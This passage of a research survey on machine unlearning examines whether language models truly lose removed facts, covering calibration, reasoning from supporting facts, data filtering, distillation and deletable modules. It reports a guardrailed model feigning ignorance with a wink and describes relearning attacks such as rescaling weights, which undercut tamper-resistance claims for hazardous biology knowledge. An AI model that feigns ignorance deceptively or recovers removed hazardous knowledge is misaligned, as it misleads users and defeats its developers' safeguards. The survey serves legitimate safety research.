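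Shen and colleagues used either questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws as reference prompts, or harmful requests that the model refuses on safety grounds. Questions about imaginary things should move the forgotten facts towards the model's state for unfamiliar names, the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues describe, whereas harmful requests have nothing to do with missing knowledge. Yet when Llama 2 had to forget common facts, its replies resembled a set of model refusals about equally well with either choice (0.65 for imaginary things and 0.69 for harmful requests), so a reader couldn't tell from the replies which state had produced them.

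ReVa, the method Gu and colleagues propose, derives a direction from 20 questions that an RMU model already declines, then trains the activations on the forget set towards that direction. About three quarters of the resulting refusals persisted after a second question. When training started from BLUR, a relative of RMU, nearly all of them persisted. These refusals are much more stable than those produced by training on the phrase.

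But the ReVa model's multiple-choice answers don't match its free-text answers. It declined 61% of the questions in free text but picked "I don't know" on only 7% of the multiple-choice ones, less often than the RMU model it started from and well below the 20% expected from random picking. The multiple-choice format may push a model to choose a substantive answer, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge the weakness on multiple choice. Still, if the model represented the question as open, one would expect that to affect its multiple-choice answers as well as its free-text ones.

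A model's claim not to know something can also be an act. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) includes examples from Llama 2 with a guardrail, a safeguard added without retraining the model. When asked about the device that lets Hermione travel through time, the model gives a reply that includes "blinks innocently", a denial of having heard of such a thing, and a wink.

### Confidence and bets

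A statement of ignorance is more believable if the model's bets agree with it. Suppose that a model earns one point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. If its best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns

p − c(1 − p)

points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A model that gives each of 200 cities a probability of 0.005 should guess Zhu's birthplace when mistakes are free, and decline as soon as a mistake costs a hundredth of a point. A model that says "I don't know" but has 90% confidence in Shanghai should still take the bet when a mistake costs five points. Varying c would reveal the difference, provided that the model is trying to score well. None of the unlearning experiments described here includes such a test.

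Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* used it to check the probabilities of Qwen3.5-27B before relying on them to judge what the model knew. Rescaling the probabilities reduced the error from 0.144 to 0.062.

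Good calibration doesn't prove ignorance, however. In the twelve-city example, the suppressed model assigns its top-ranked city a probability of about 0.09 and is never right, so its calibration error is 0.09, lower than Qwen's before rescaling. A tester also has to check the probability of the true answer. Kaleem's RMU model gave the true answer a log-probability 8 nats below that of a never-taught model, making the probability about 3,000 times lower. Hedging in the text would not make that gap look like ordinary uncertainty.

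The strongest evidence that unlearning creates something like real uncertainty comes from classifiers that Hager and colleagues trained on slightly unlearned models. The classifiers predicted whether the original model would answer hard science questions correctly. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they had better Brier scores than classifiers trained without unlearning. An unlearned model's activations must therefore have something in common with those of a model given a question that is hard for it.

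Most of the gain came from lower overall confidence. In only 4 of the 12 comparisons, the classifiers got better at separating questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and deletes no facts, beat the ordinary classifiers in 11 of 12. Because random noise can produce the signal at least as well, the signal doesn't show that the model has registered a missing fact, and may only reflect that something has gone wrong in the computation.

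For a more specific test, a researcher could use Ferrando and colleagues' directions to measure the "known" and "unknown" signals for Zhu's name before and after unlearning, and compare them with those in a chat model that was never taught about Zhu. If the "known" signal stayed strong after unlearning and the model named a wrong city, the familiarity account would explain the confabulation. If the "unknown" signal was strong and the model declined to answer, the researcher could suppress that signal and see whether the model then said "Shanghai" more often than the never-taught model did under the same treatment.

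## Reasoning about a fact that has been removed

The third premise of the full claim about edited models is that a model can lack a fact and still reason about it. "Reasoning about a fact" covers three abilities, and an edit can damage one without damaging the others.

The easiest kind of reasoning about a removed fact is using it once someone supplies it. If a user writes that Zhu was born in Shanghai and asks which sea is nearest to Zhu's birthplace, the model has to read the city from the prompt and know some geography.

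The conclusion a model should draw from evidence depends on the probability it started with. Suppose the prompt mentions a school record that is 100 times as likely to exist if Zhu was born in Shanghai as if Zhu was born elsewhere. A model that gave each of 200 cities a probability of 0.005 should raise Shanghai to about 0.33. If the developer had lowered Shanghai's probability to one in a million, the model should only reach about 0.0001, even if it handles the evidence perfectly. The odds should grow by a factor of 100 in both models, so a tester has to measure the change in odds as well as the final answer.

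The hardest kind of reasoning is deriving the fact from other things the model knows, when the prompt doesn't state it. Yang's proposed test of discovery is meant to measure this ability, so it uses theorems and algorithms rather than facts like Zhu's birthplace.

### Yang's trial, with string matching as the example

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a pattern in a text. A simpler method lines the pattern up with the start of the text and compares letter by letter. After a mismatch, it moves the pattern one place along and starts again from the pattern's first letter. For a text of n letters and a pattern of m letters, this can take about n × m comparisons.

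KMP needs only about n + m steps, because it never goes back over text it has already read. Take the pattern ABABC and the text ABABABC. The first four letters match and the fifth doesn't. The last two letters that matched, AB, are also the first two letters of the pattern, so KMP slides the pattern along two places and continues from its third letter. It looks up these overlaps in a table called the prefix function, which it computes from the pattern before the search begins.

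Yang would run the trial in four steps:

1. List the forget-closure of KMP, which is the algorithm together with everything that leads to it. This includes its code and proofs, paraphrases of them, the building blocks that entail it, chains of inference that reconstruct it, and other formulations that give the same result.
2. Make the model unlearn the whole list, and check for leftovers with rewordings, probes and a little retraining.
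3. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, such as a programming environment, and ask for an efficient way to find a pattern in a text.
4. Run the resulting program on hidden test cases and measure its running time. A long text of nothing but A's would expose the obvious method if the pattern were a long run of A's ending in B.

If the program passes and the checks found no leaks, Yang counts the result as evidence that the model constructed the algorithm. If the program fails, the claim that the model can make discoveries remains unsupported.

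In the example, Yang suggests that the model might reason about prefix functions in the third step. But the prefix function is the main building block of KMP, so under the first step it belongs in the forget-closure. If the tester leaves it in the model, the model starts with most of the invention, but removing it raises the same question about whatever leads to the prefix function.

### Where the removal has to stop

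The problem is easier to see with family relations, which Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use in their experiments in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In their example, the fact to be removed is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so it can work out the removed fact. Suppose that Wyatt also has a sister, Iris, and that the developer keeps removing any fact that helps the model work out the first one.

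| Removed so far | What still leads to the target |
|---|---|
| Camila's child is Wyatt | Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| Also: Wyatt's father is Xavier | Xavier's child is Wyatt, so Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| Also: Xavier's child is Wyatt | Wyatt's sister is Iris, and Iris's father is Xavier |
| Also: Iris's father is Xavier | Xavier's child is Iris, so Iris's father is Xavier |

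The developer could remove the marriage instead, but "Xavier's wife is Camila" would restore it. Removing the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child would block this route at once, but the model would then get other families wrong too. (The rule is only a good guess in any case, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage.)

Wu and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. Let K be the facts the model knows, R the rules it can apply, U the facts removed, and Ω(K, R) everything that follows from K by those rules. A fact k is deeply unlearned if

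k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

A model in this state can't derive k from what it has kept, however well it reasons. But in Yang's trial, the algorithm has to follow from the permitted axioms, or no model could pass. So the forget-closure can't contain everything that implies the target, and the tester has to choose how much to remove. If the tester removes too little, a model that passes may be recalling the algorithm, or taking one easy step from something it recalls. Removing too much also takes away the means of reasoning, because a theorem ultimately depends on axioms and rules of inference that other proofs need.

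The trial is still useful, but it measures how much the model can work out from what it kept, so the tester has to report both what was removed and what related knowledge remained. Reinventing KMP is a much smaller achievement if the model still knows the prefix function than if that was removed too.

### Removing the supporting facts in practice

Wu and colleagues trained four language models on 700 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove individual family facts with four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. Making one fact impossible to derive from the others could require removing more than ten facts. For over half of the facts, at least six different sets of facts could be removed to achieve this, each with nothing unnecessary in it. No method removed 80% of such a set while keeping 80% of everything else. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77%, and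 most of what it lost was other family facts.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* tested this on facts from the Harry Potter novels that two larger models had already learned, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It compared removing 100 target facts alone, removing them with all the supporting facts its search had found, and removing them with a minimum cut. The minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every supporting path found, where a fact has more weight if the model's confidence in it is higher. These are the results for gradient ascent. The path score runs from 0, if the supporting paths are as strong as before, to 1, if all of them are broken.

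| Removed | Gemma 4 31B: path score | Gemma: reasoning test | Qwen3.5-27B: path score | Qwen: reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.814 | 0 | 0.900 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.740 | 0.799 | 0.894 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.926 | 0.886 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.874 |

Gemma's score of zero on the reasoning test, which NPO also produced, seems to be weak evidence for the second half of the dilemma, because the puzzles don't require knowing how Harry Potter characters are related. Zero is also lower than guessing should give, and the same model still scored 0.738 on a test of general knowledge, down from 0.760. Gradient ascent probably broke the way Gemma produces certain kinds of answer. Qwen lost nearly as many supporting paths but hardly any of its reasoning ability, so the damage isn't inevitable, at least when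 the removed facts are about fictional families and not about logic.

The same work suggests that testers will struggle to list a forget-closure. A search based on Gemma's written answers found supporting paths for 76% of the targets. Adding names read from Gemma's intermediate layers raised this to 93%, but the search still found only about half as many paths as a search of a fact graph built from the novels.

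When a model writes out its reasoning, the removed fact can also survive there. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that conventional methods fail to remove sensitive information from the written reasoning and often make the model reason worse.

### Chains that run through the removed fact

In the family example, the removed fact can be deduced from the remaining ones. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies questions where the removed fact is a step towards the answer. To say where Tesla's chief executive was born, a model has to connect Tesla to Elon Musk and Musk to Pretoria. If it has lost the first connection, it should be unable to answer.

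After NPO combined with training on a retain set, Llama 3.1 8B still ranked the right answer first on 90.0% of the chained questions, compared with 98.1% before. But it also still got 66.8% of the direct questions right, so many of the linking facts had never been removed. Phi-3.5 Mini provides clearer evidence, because after the same treatment it got 36.6% of the direct questions right but 88.5% of the chained ones.

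A model without the link from Tesla to Musk cannot follow the chain, so we shouldn't credit Phi with reasoning around the gap. Either the link was still there and worked inside a longer question, or the model connected Tesla with Pretoria directly, from memory or by a good guess. Success on these questions is therefore mostly a sign of leftover knowledge, whereas success in the family example could come from inference. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends such tests beyond simple chains to other patterns of inference and combines them with attempts to recover the facts.

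### Facts that the model has already inferred

A developer might delete every sentence that states a fact and every short chain of statements that implies it, and still leave evidence scattered over thousands of documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can put such evidence together. It trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and no document identified the place. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the country and its food.

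To rule out lucky answers, the researchers compared the results with how often the model gave the same answer about a different unknown city. GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on complex structures. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts stated in earlier training to make inferences about later training data.

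GPT-3.5 failed at the city task when the researchers put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. It had therefore probably worked out the city during training and stored the result. This complicates Yang's trial, because a model might also have inferred a theorem from scattered remarks during training. It would then only recall the theorem in the test, and the trial wouldn't observe the reasoning that produced it.

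### Twenty algorithms, unlearned one at a time

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Yang's trial with 20 well-known algorithms, including KMP. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards. For each algorithm, they made a separate copy of each model forget it.

They first trained the copy on examples of not knowing the algorithm. Then they asked it questions about the algorithm, and a second language model judged the answers. An answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing. To stop the copy from succeeding just by opening with a refusal, they made its replies begin with "Okay, I remember it:". On new questions, an average of 90–96% of the answers revealed nothing about the algorithm.

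In the recovery phase, the copy got a programming problem with a time limit calibrated to the target algorithm. It had 128 attempts, each with up to 20 rounds in which it could run code. When a submission failed, a checking module explained why without giving the solution. The module was the same unlearned copy with a different prompt. Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program and threw out any that had passed by a trick.

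For 9 of the 20 algorithms, including KMP, none of the three models reinvented the algorithm without a hint. The results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, given as the percentage of attempts that succeeded, show how much hints helped.

| Algorithm | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint | Original, no hint | Original, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 55.5 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 100 | 100 |
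| KMP | 0 | 15.6 | 56.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Moore vote (majority item in a list) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Manacher (longest palindrome) | 0 | 0 | 31.2 | 94.5 | 99.2 |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 38.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 | 80.7 | 79.3 |

The step-by-step hint describes the whole algorithm, so it tests the first ability, using knowledge that someone supplies. On average, unlearning left this ability largely intact. But with Manacher's algorithm, the unlearned copy succeeded less than a third as often as the original, even when both had full instructions. Its failure without a hint may therefore come partly from damage to the model, and not only from an inability to invent the algorithm. The result for Strassen's algorithm isn't evidence about the effect of unlearning, because the original Qwen model couldn't solve that problem without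 a hint either.

Without the checking module, the models' replies got shorter from round to round, and some models stopped attempting the problem or attributed their failures to the test environment, which Zhao and colleagues call "thought collapse". With the module, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average success rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1%, and using a stronger outside model as the checker raised it to 36.6%. But the model reinvented 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three conditions, so feedback raised its success rate on algorithms it could already reinvent without adding new ones.

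Zhao and colleagues also tried a much milder intervention than unlearning. They left the weights unchanged and blocked the tokens that begin the names of an algorithm and related algorithms. Across four models that reason in writing, the success rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate fell from 69.5% to zero on the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network in two. Blocking the tokens also lowered scores on unrelated tests, but too slightly to explain these drops. The algorithm was still in the weights, but without its name the model could neither recall nor reinvent it. A model's failure to derive an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

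### Whether the success rate is an upper bound

Zhao and colleagues accept that their unlearning may have left some knowledge in place. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because leftover knowledge can help a model but not hinder it, so a truly ignorant model should do no better than theirs. They therefore treat the success rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent such algorithms.

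The argument assumes that unlearning left the model's ability to invent intact, but the training makes that doubtful. The judge gave no reward to any answer that correctly stated the algorithm's core mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation, so the training discouraged reinvention as well as recall. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge also penalised the suggestion that a priority queue, a data structure that returns its smallest item first, could solve shortest-path problems, although a newcomer might well have that idea on the way to reinventing the algorithm.

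Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by training only on questions about concepts and never on the programming problems. They also point out that the hints worked, which is a fair reply for most of the algorithms, but general damage is harder to dismiss for some. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6% in the copy that unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform (a step in decompressing files), and to 53.3% in the copy that unlearned the Hungarian algorithm for assigning tasks. Both are among the nine algorithms that no model reinvented.

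A model that was never taught the target might therefore do better than the unlearned ones, so the reported rates could be too low as well as too high. The rates support the more modest conclusion that small models trained in this way rarely find the harder algorithms without help. Zhao and colleagues name retraining without the target as future work.

### Ignorance as an aid to invention

D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, studied whether a language model that knew nothing about a subject would have ideas that experts miss, as newcomers to a field sometimes do. They asked the model for new ideas and measured how novel, useful and feasible these were, rather than checking whether it could rediscover a known result.

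The researchers made models naive in two ways. For models with about 1 billion parameters, they filtered the subject out of all the training data. For models with 7 billion parameters, they relied on catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to lose knowledge that its continued training no longer contains. They trained these models for two or three more passes than usual on data without the subject, until the models' scores on the subject dropped. They had tried standard unlearning first, but the models tended to become incoherent or refuse to answer.

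Each naive model produced 32 ideas for each of three problems in its subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a "mentor", developed the ideas into proposals, which GPT-5.6 Luna graded. For comparison, D'Ambrosio and colleagues used ordinary models of the same size, with and without an instruction to pretend they had never heard of the subject.

| Subject | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
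| Dental hygiene | More novel | More novel |
| Neuroevolution (evolving neural networks) | No difference | More novel |
| Vaccination | Not tested | More novel |
| Backpropagation | Not tested | No difference |

When asked about cleaning teeth, the ordinary small model proposed floss holders and toothbrushes with Bluetooth, while the naive one proposed a "tongue stone" that users push around their mouths with their tongues. The naive model's ideas were less feasible at first, but after the mentor's work they were as feasible as the ordinary model's and still more novel. Telling a model to pretend ignorance did not have the same effect. Li and colleagues found much the same with forecasts.

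This is some evidence for the third premise. A model that never read about dental care could still apply what it knew about materials and mouths to a dental problem. The advantage disappeared when the subject was too hard for a model of that size, so the model must already have the general ability. But nobody built a tongue stone to test the idea, and a grade for novelty doesn't show that the reasoning behind an idea is sound. The larger models also hadn't fully forgotten their subjects. Since they received extra training, a useful comparison would be with models that got the same amount of extra training with the subject left in.

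D'Ambrosio and colleagues also faced Yang's boundary problem, because fluoride belongs to dental care but has many other uses. They didn't want to remove fluoride altogether, partly so that a naive model could still discover what it does for teeth.

### Telling a derivation from a memory

If an unlearned model produces KMP, we can't tell from the program alone whether the model reasoned its way to the algorithm or remembered it. Those who think it reasoned can point out that it passed the checks for leftover knowledge and that the algorithm follows from things any programmer knows. Sceptics can reply that those checks miss hidden facts, that Zhao and colleagues' models had seen KMP many times, and that a partial memory may be enough to guide the search.

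The best control is a model that was never taught the fact, tested on the same task. With the general hint, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking found KMP in 20 of 128 attempts. If a copy that had never read about KMP also succeeded about 20 times, reasoning would be enough to explain the result. If it never succeeded, the unlearned model was probably using some remaining knowledge of KMP. If it succeeded 60 times, the unlearning must have damaged something besides memory.

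The time a model takes is a weaker clue. Recall should be quick, and a derivation should take longer the more supporting steps the tester removes. Qwen3-4B-Thinking reinvented some algorithms without a hint, and it reinvented each of these in the first round of at least one attempt. It may have recalled them, or the problems may have been easy enough for a competent programmer to solve at once. A tester could separate these explanations by timing the model on newly invented problems of similar difficulty, which it can't have memorised.

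The model's errors along the way give more evidence about how it reached the answer. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one place to all others by repeatedly picking the nearest place not yet dealt with and updating the distances to its neighbours. In one successful attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking first wrote a program that treated every road as equally long, then submitted an older algorithm that was too slow, and finally tried scanning for the nearest remaining place. This looks like someone working a problem out, but the model introduced the scan as what one would do without a heap, the usual way to build a priority queue. Someone who had never seen the algorithm would have less reason to contrast the versions with and without a heap, although the problem statement did list a heap library among the available tools.

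In a more revealing attempt, which failed, the model considered using a priority queue to take places in order of their current distance, which is the right idea. It then dropped the idea on the grounds that it belonged to Prim's algorithm, a method for a different problem, and went back to the slow program. After 20 rounds it suggested that the time limit might be a mistake. An ignorant model would have no reason to reject a promising idea. The training had penalised suggesting this use of a priority queue, so the edit probably caused the rejection.

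Arbitrary details can also show that a model remembered an answer rather than working it out. Strassen's method multiplies two matrices using seven products of their parts, where the ordinary method needs eight, and there are many equivalent ways to choose the seven. A model that writes down exactly Strassen's choice, in the textbook order, has most likely remembered it, while a model that finds an equivalent set that is not in the literature has most likely worked it out.

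If a developer removes a dangerous protocol from a model and a user still gets the protocol from it, the remedy depends on how the model produced it. If traces of the protocol remained in the model, the developer needs to remove it more thoroughly. If the model derived the protocol from ordinary chemistry, more thorough removal won't help, and the developer has to remove some of the chemistry or control who can use the model.

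## Models built without the knowledge

It is always possible that an unlearned model still stores the fact. This is less of a concern if the model never learned the fact, or if the developer can delete the part of the model that learned it. Models built in these ways are the best place to look for what the full claim requires, a model that doesn't store the fact but can still reason as well as before.

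### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They had another model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

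They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored the text of each answer separately, much as Shone and Dunlap did with their unlearned models. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, unlike most of Shone and Dunlap's models.

On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Knowledge of ordinary biology can be enough to rule out some wrong options, so the higher scores don't mean the filtered models are less ignorant of that subject.

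O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' answers at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The Wikipedia result is clearer evidence that the knowledge was absent, because the unrelated text was unlikely to teach the answers.

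Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of other knowledge, text comprehension and everyday reasoning. The filtered models also did well on 1,000 new questions about the missing information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the passage, which suggests that their processing was disrupted rather than that they were ignorant.

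### What slow relearning can prove

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the retraining result. An attention layer multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If a developer multiplies the query weights by eight and divides the key weights by eight, the products and the model's answers stay the same. But each retraining step now changes the model's behaviour by a different amount.

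They rescaled O'Brien and colleagues' published models in this way and retrained them on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on the retraining questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn fast | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The unfiltered model with slowed relearning had been trained on all the biology text, yet it ended up scoring slightly lower than the filtered model on the other questions. Slow relearning therefore can't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

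Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering may offer little or no protection against retraining. The table supports this claim less strongly, because even the faster filtered model stayed six points behind the unfiltered one on the other questions, though the gap is uncertain with three runs each. The experiment was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', which ran for 10,000 steps, and it used plain gradient descent, for which the effect of rescaling is easiest to predict.

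Fast relearning doesn't prove that a fact was hidden, either. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose internal representation contains no information about the answers, yet it learns them in a single step when the retraining data include them. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing models on facts left out of the retraining data. For a model trained on filtered data, the main evidence that it lacks a fact is the record of what it was trained on, and relearning tests can only support that evidence.

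### What a filter lets through

That record is only as reliable as the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that models can learn effectively from short passages inside longer documents. Filtering whole documents therefore means either keeping such passages or throwing away a lot of harmless text. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

A model may be able to recall a fact without training on a passage that states it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models recalled facts even though a search had found no training text that mentioned both parts of the fact together. The experimenters attributed this to common answers and to transfer from related facts. Even if a developer deleted every page that named Zhu, a model could still infer Zhu's birthplace from a page about "the Shanghai-born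 winner" of a prize and another that linked the prize to Zhu's employer.

*DETER* (2026) trains a model on filtered data while also training it against the removed documents that the filter scored highest. This made the knowledge harder to acquire through later retraining than filtering alone did, with limited damage to other abilities. But it reintroduces suppression, because the model has been exposed to the unwanted text, if only as something to avoid. The model is therefore no longer a never-taught model, and it may over-suppress true answers.

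### Copying a model into a fresh network

Filtering can't help with a model that already exists. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppress the knowledge in such a model. They then use distillation, training a new network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of the suppressed model (the teacher).

In their key experiment, Lee and colleagues used a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove. They also used a teacher model trained only on the English half, which behaved like a model never taught Korean. They trained two students to match the teacher almost perfectly on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. When both were then retrained on Korean, the first relearned it quickly, while the second took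 about as long as the teacher did to learn it. The students had behaved almost identically before the retraining, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

A network with random weights contains nothing about Zhu, and during distillation it learns only from the teacher's probabilities. The training text doesn't have to be filtered, so it may even include "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". But the student is trained to match the teacher's prediction after "native of", whatever the next word in the text is. If Shanghai has no influence on the teacher's outputs, the student cannot learn that Zhu is from there. A student that starts from the old weights already links Zhu to Shanghai and only has to suppress that link to match the teacher.

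This protection can fail if the teacher over-suppresses the fact. If the teacher were the suppressed model from the twelve-city example, a student that gave each city a probability of 1/12 could reduce its loss by ln(12/11), or 0.087 nats, by learning to avoid Shanghai too. The student could learn this avoidance, which reveals the answer, if the text used for copying includes questions about Zhu's birthplace. Lee and colleagues tested broad skills such as Korean and arithmetic, so their results don't show how often this happens with single facts.

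Starting from random weights also means paying for much of the original training again. To save computation, Lee and colleagues damage the suppressed model and then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ are the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to give up. With both α and β at 1, this is a fresh start. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version, which still started partly from the old weights, matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

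The results were less impressive for Gemma 2, a public model with 2 billion parameters. The repaired model relearned hazardous knowledge more slowly, but scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of copying text, only 0.015% of the size of the original training data. They also used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. All the old links remained when the copying began, so this result is much weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone than one from a fresh network would be.

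One of the researchers has since argued that robust removal that takes little compute may be impossible, because so much of the network has to change. Damaging the network makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the result still needs testing. But companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could make the large model unlearn dangerous knowledge before distilling it, at little extra cost.

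### Modules that a developer can delete

A developer who knows in advance which subjects are sensitive can try to keep them in separate parts of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, developed at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a small group of neurons, called a module, to each layer for every sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged feed-forward part is

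h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the general part, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the general part. Deleting the module after training should therefore remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

In the main experiment on real data, each batch of sensitive text had a 50% chance of updating the general weights, although Anthropic's summary describes them as temporarily frozen during such training. Some virology could therefore have ended up in weights that remain after the module is removed.

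To measure what remains, Roland and colleagues compare each model with one trained on everything. A compute ratio of 0.65 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as the full model did 65% of the way through its training. On a set of children's stories, they compared the reduced model with a model trained on filtered data:

| What the models predicted | Filtered data | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
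| Sensitive topics that were kept, on average | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| One removed topic (stories about deadlines) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

A model trained without any stories about deadlines still learns a good deal about how such stories go. The reduced model did slightly worse than that model, so deleting a module may also cause a little damage.

The reduced model also came close to matching the filtered models in a more realistic test, with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It withstood retraining about as well as they did, but the retraining used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between the reduced and full models on the removed subject widened as size increased. Roland and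 colleagues caution that larger reduced models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

GRAM did much better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated unlabelled virology as harmless. GRAM keeps all modules on for unlabelled text, and the module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported the same effect with an earlier method.

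A simpler design offers a stronger guarantee if the labels are good. The developer trains the base model without any sensitive text, then adds each subject through a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Deleting the adapters restores exactly the filtered model. In Roland and colleagues' tests, the design worked about as well as GRAM, but it did worse when several adapters were active at once, and it was no better than filtering when labels were missing.

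All of these modules hold whole subjects. The concurrent method in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to what is needed for someone like Zhu, because it isolates many individual facts in removable parameters, though at only one model size.

### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, kept the documents but removed the names. They replaced people, places and other named things with placeholders such as PERSON184, numbered afresh in each document. Zhu's biography would still show that people are natives of places, but it would no longer link Zhu to Shanghai. They trained an ordinary model and an anonymised one on the same texts and tuned both for each test. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

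| Test | Ordinary | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| Facts from memory (SQuAD) | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| The SQuAD questions with a passage to read | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 66.7% | 71.6% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 75.0% | 80.7% |

The low scores from memory don't show that the facts are absent from the model, because Cohen and colleagues anonymise the test questions as well as the training text. The model is asked where a placeholder was born, which it couldn't answer even if it had Zhu's whole biography in its weights. Some of the facts probably are in the weights, because the software missed 10–13% of the names in the training text. A better test would leave the names in the questions and compare the answers with those of a model that had never read about these people.

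The reading scores are better evidence of reasoning, but placeholders may make the task easier. If a question asks for a person and the passage contains only PERSON1 and PERSON2, the model has few answers to choose from.

The anonymised models were also better calibrated when they had a passage to read, with an error of 0.076 compared with 0.104. In a separate test with passages from a search engine, an anonymised model trained on 10 billion tokens declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 11% for the ordinary model. This is some evidence of more appropriate uncertainty, but about the quality of the passages rather than a particular missing fact.

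### A memory with an off switch

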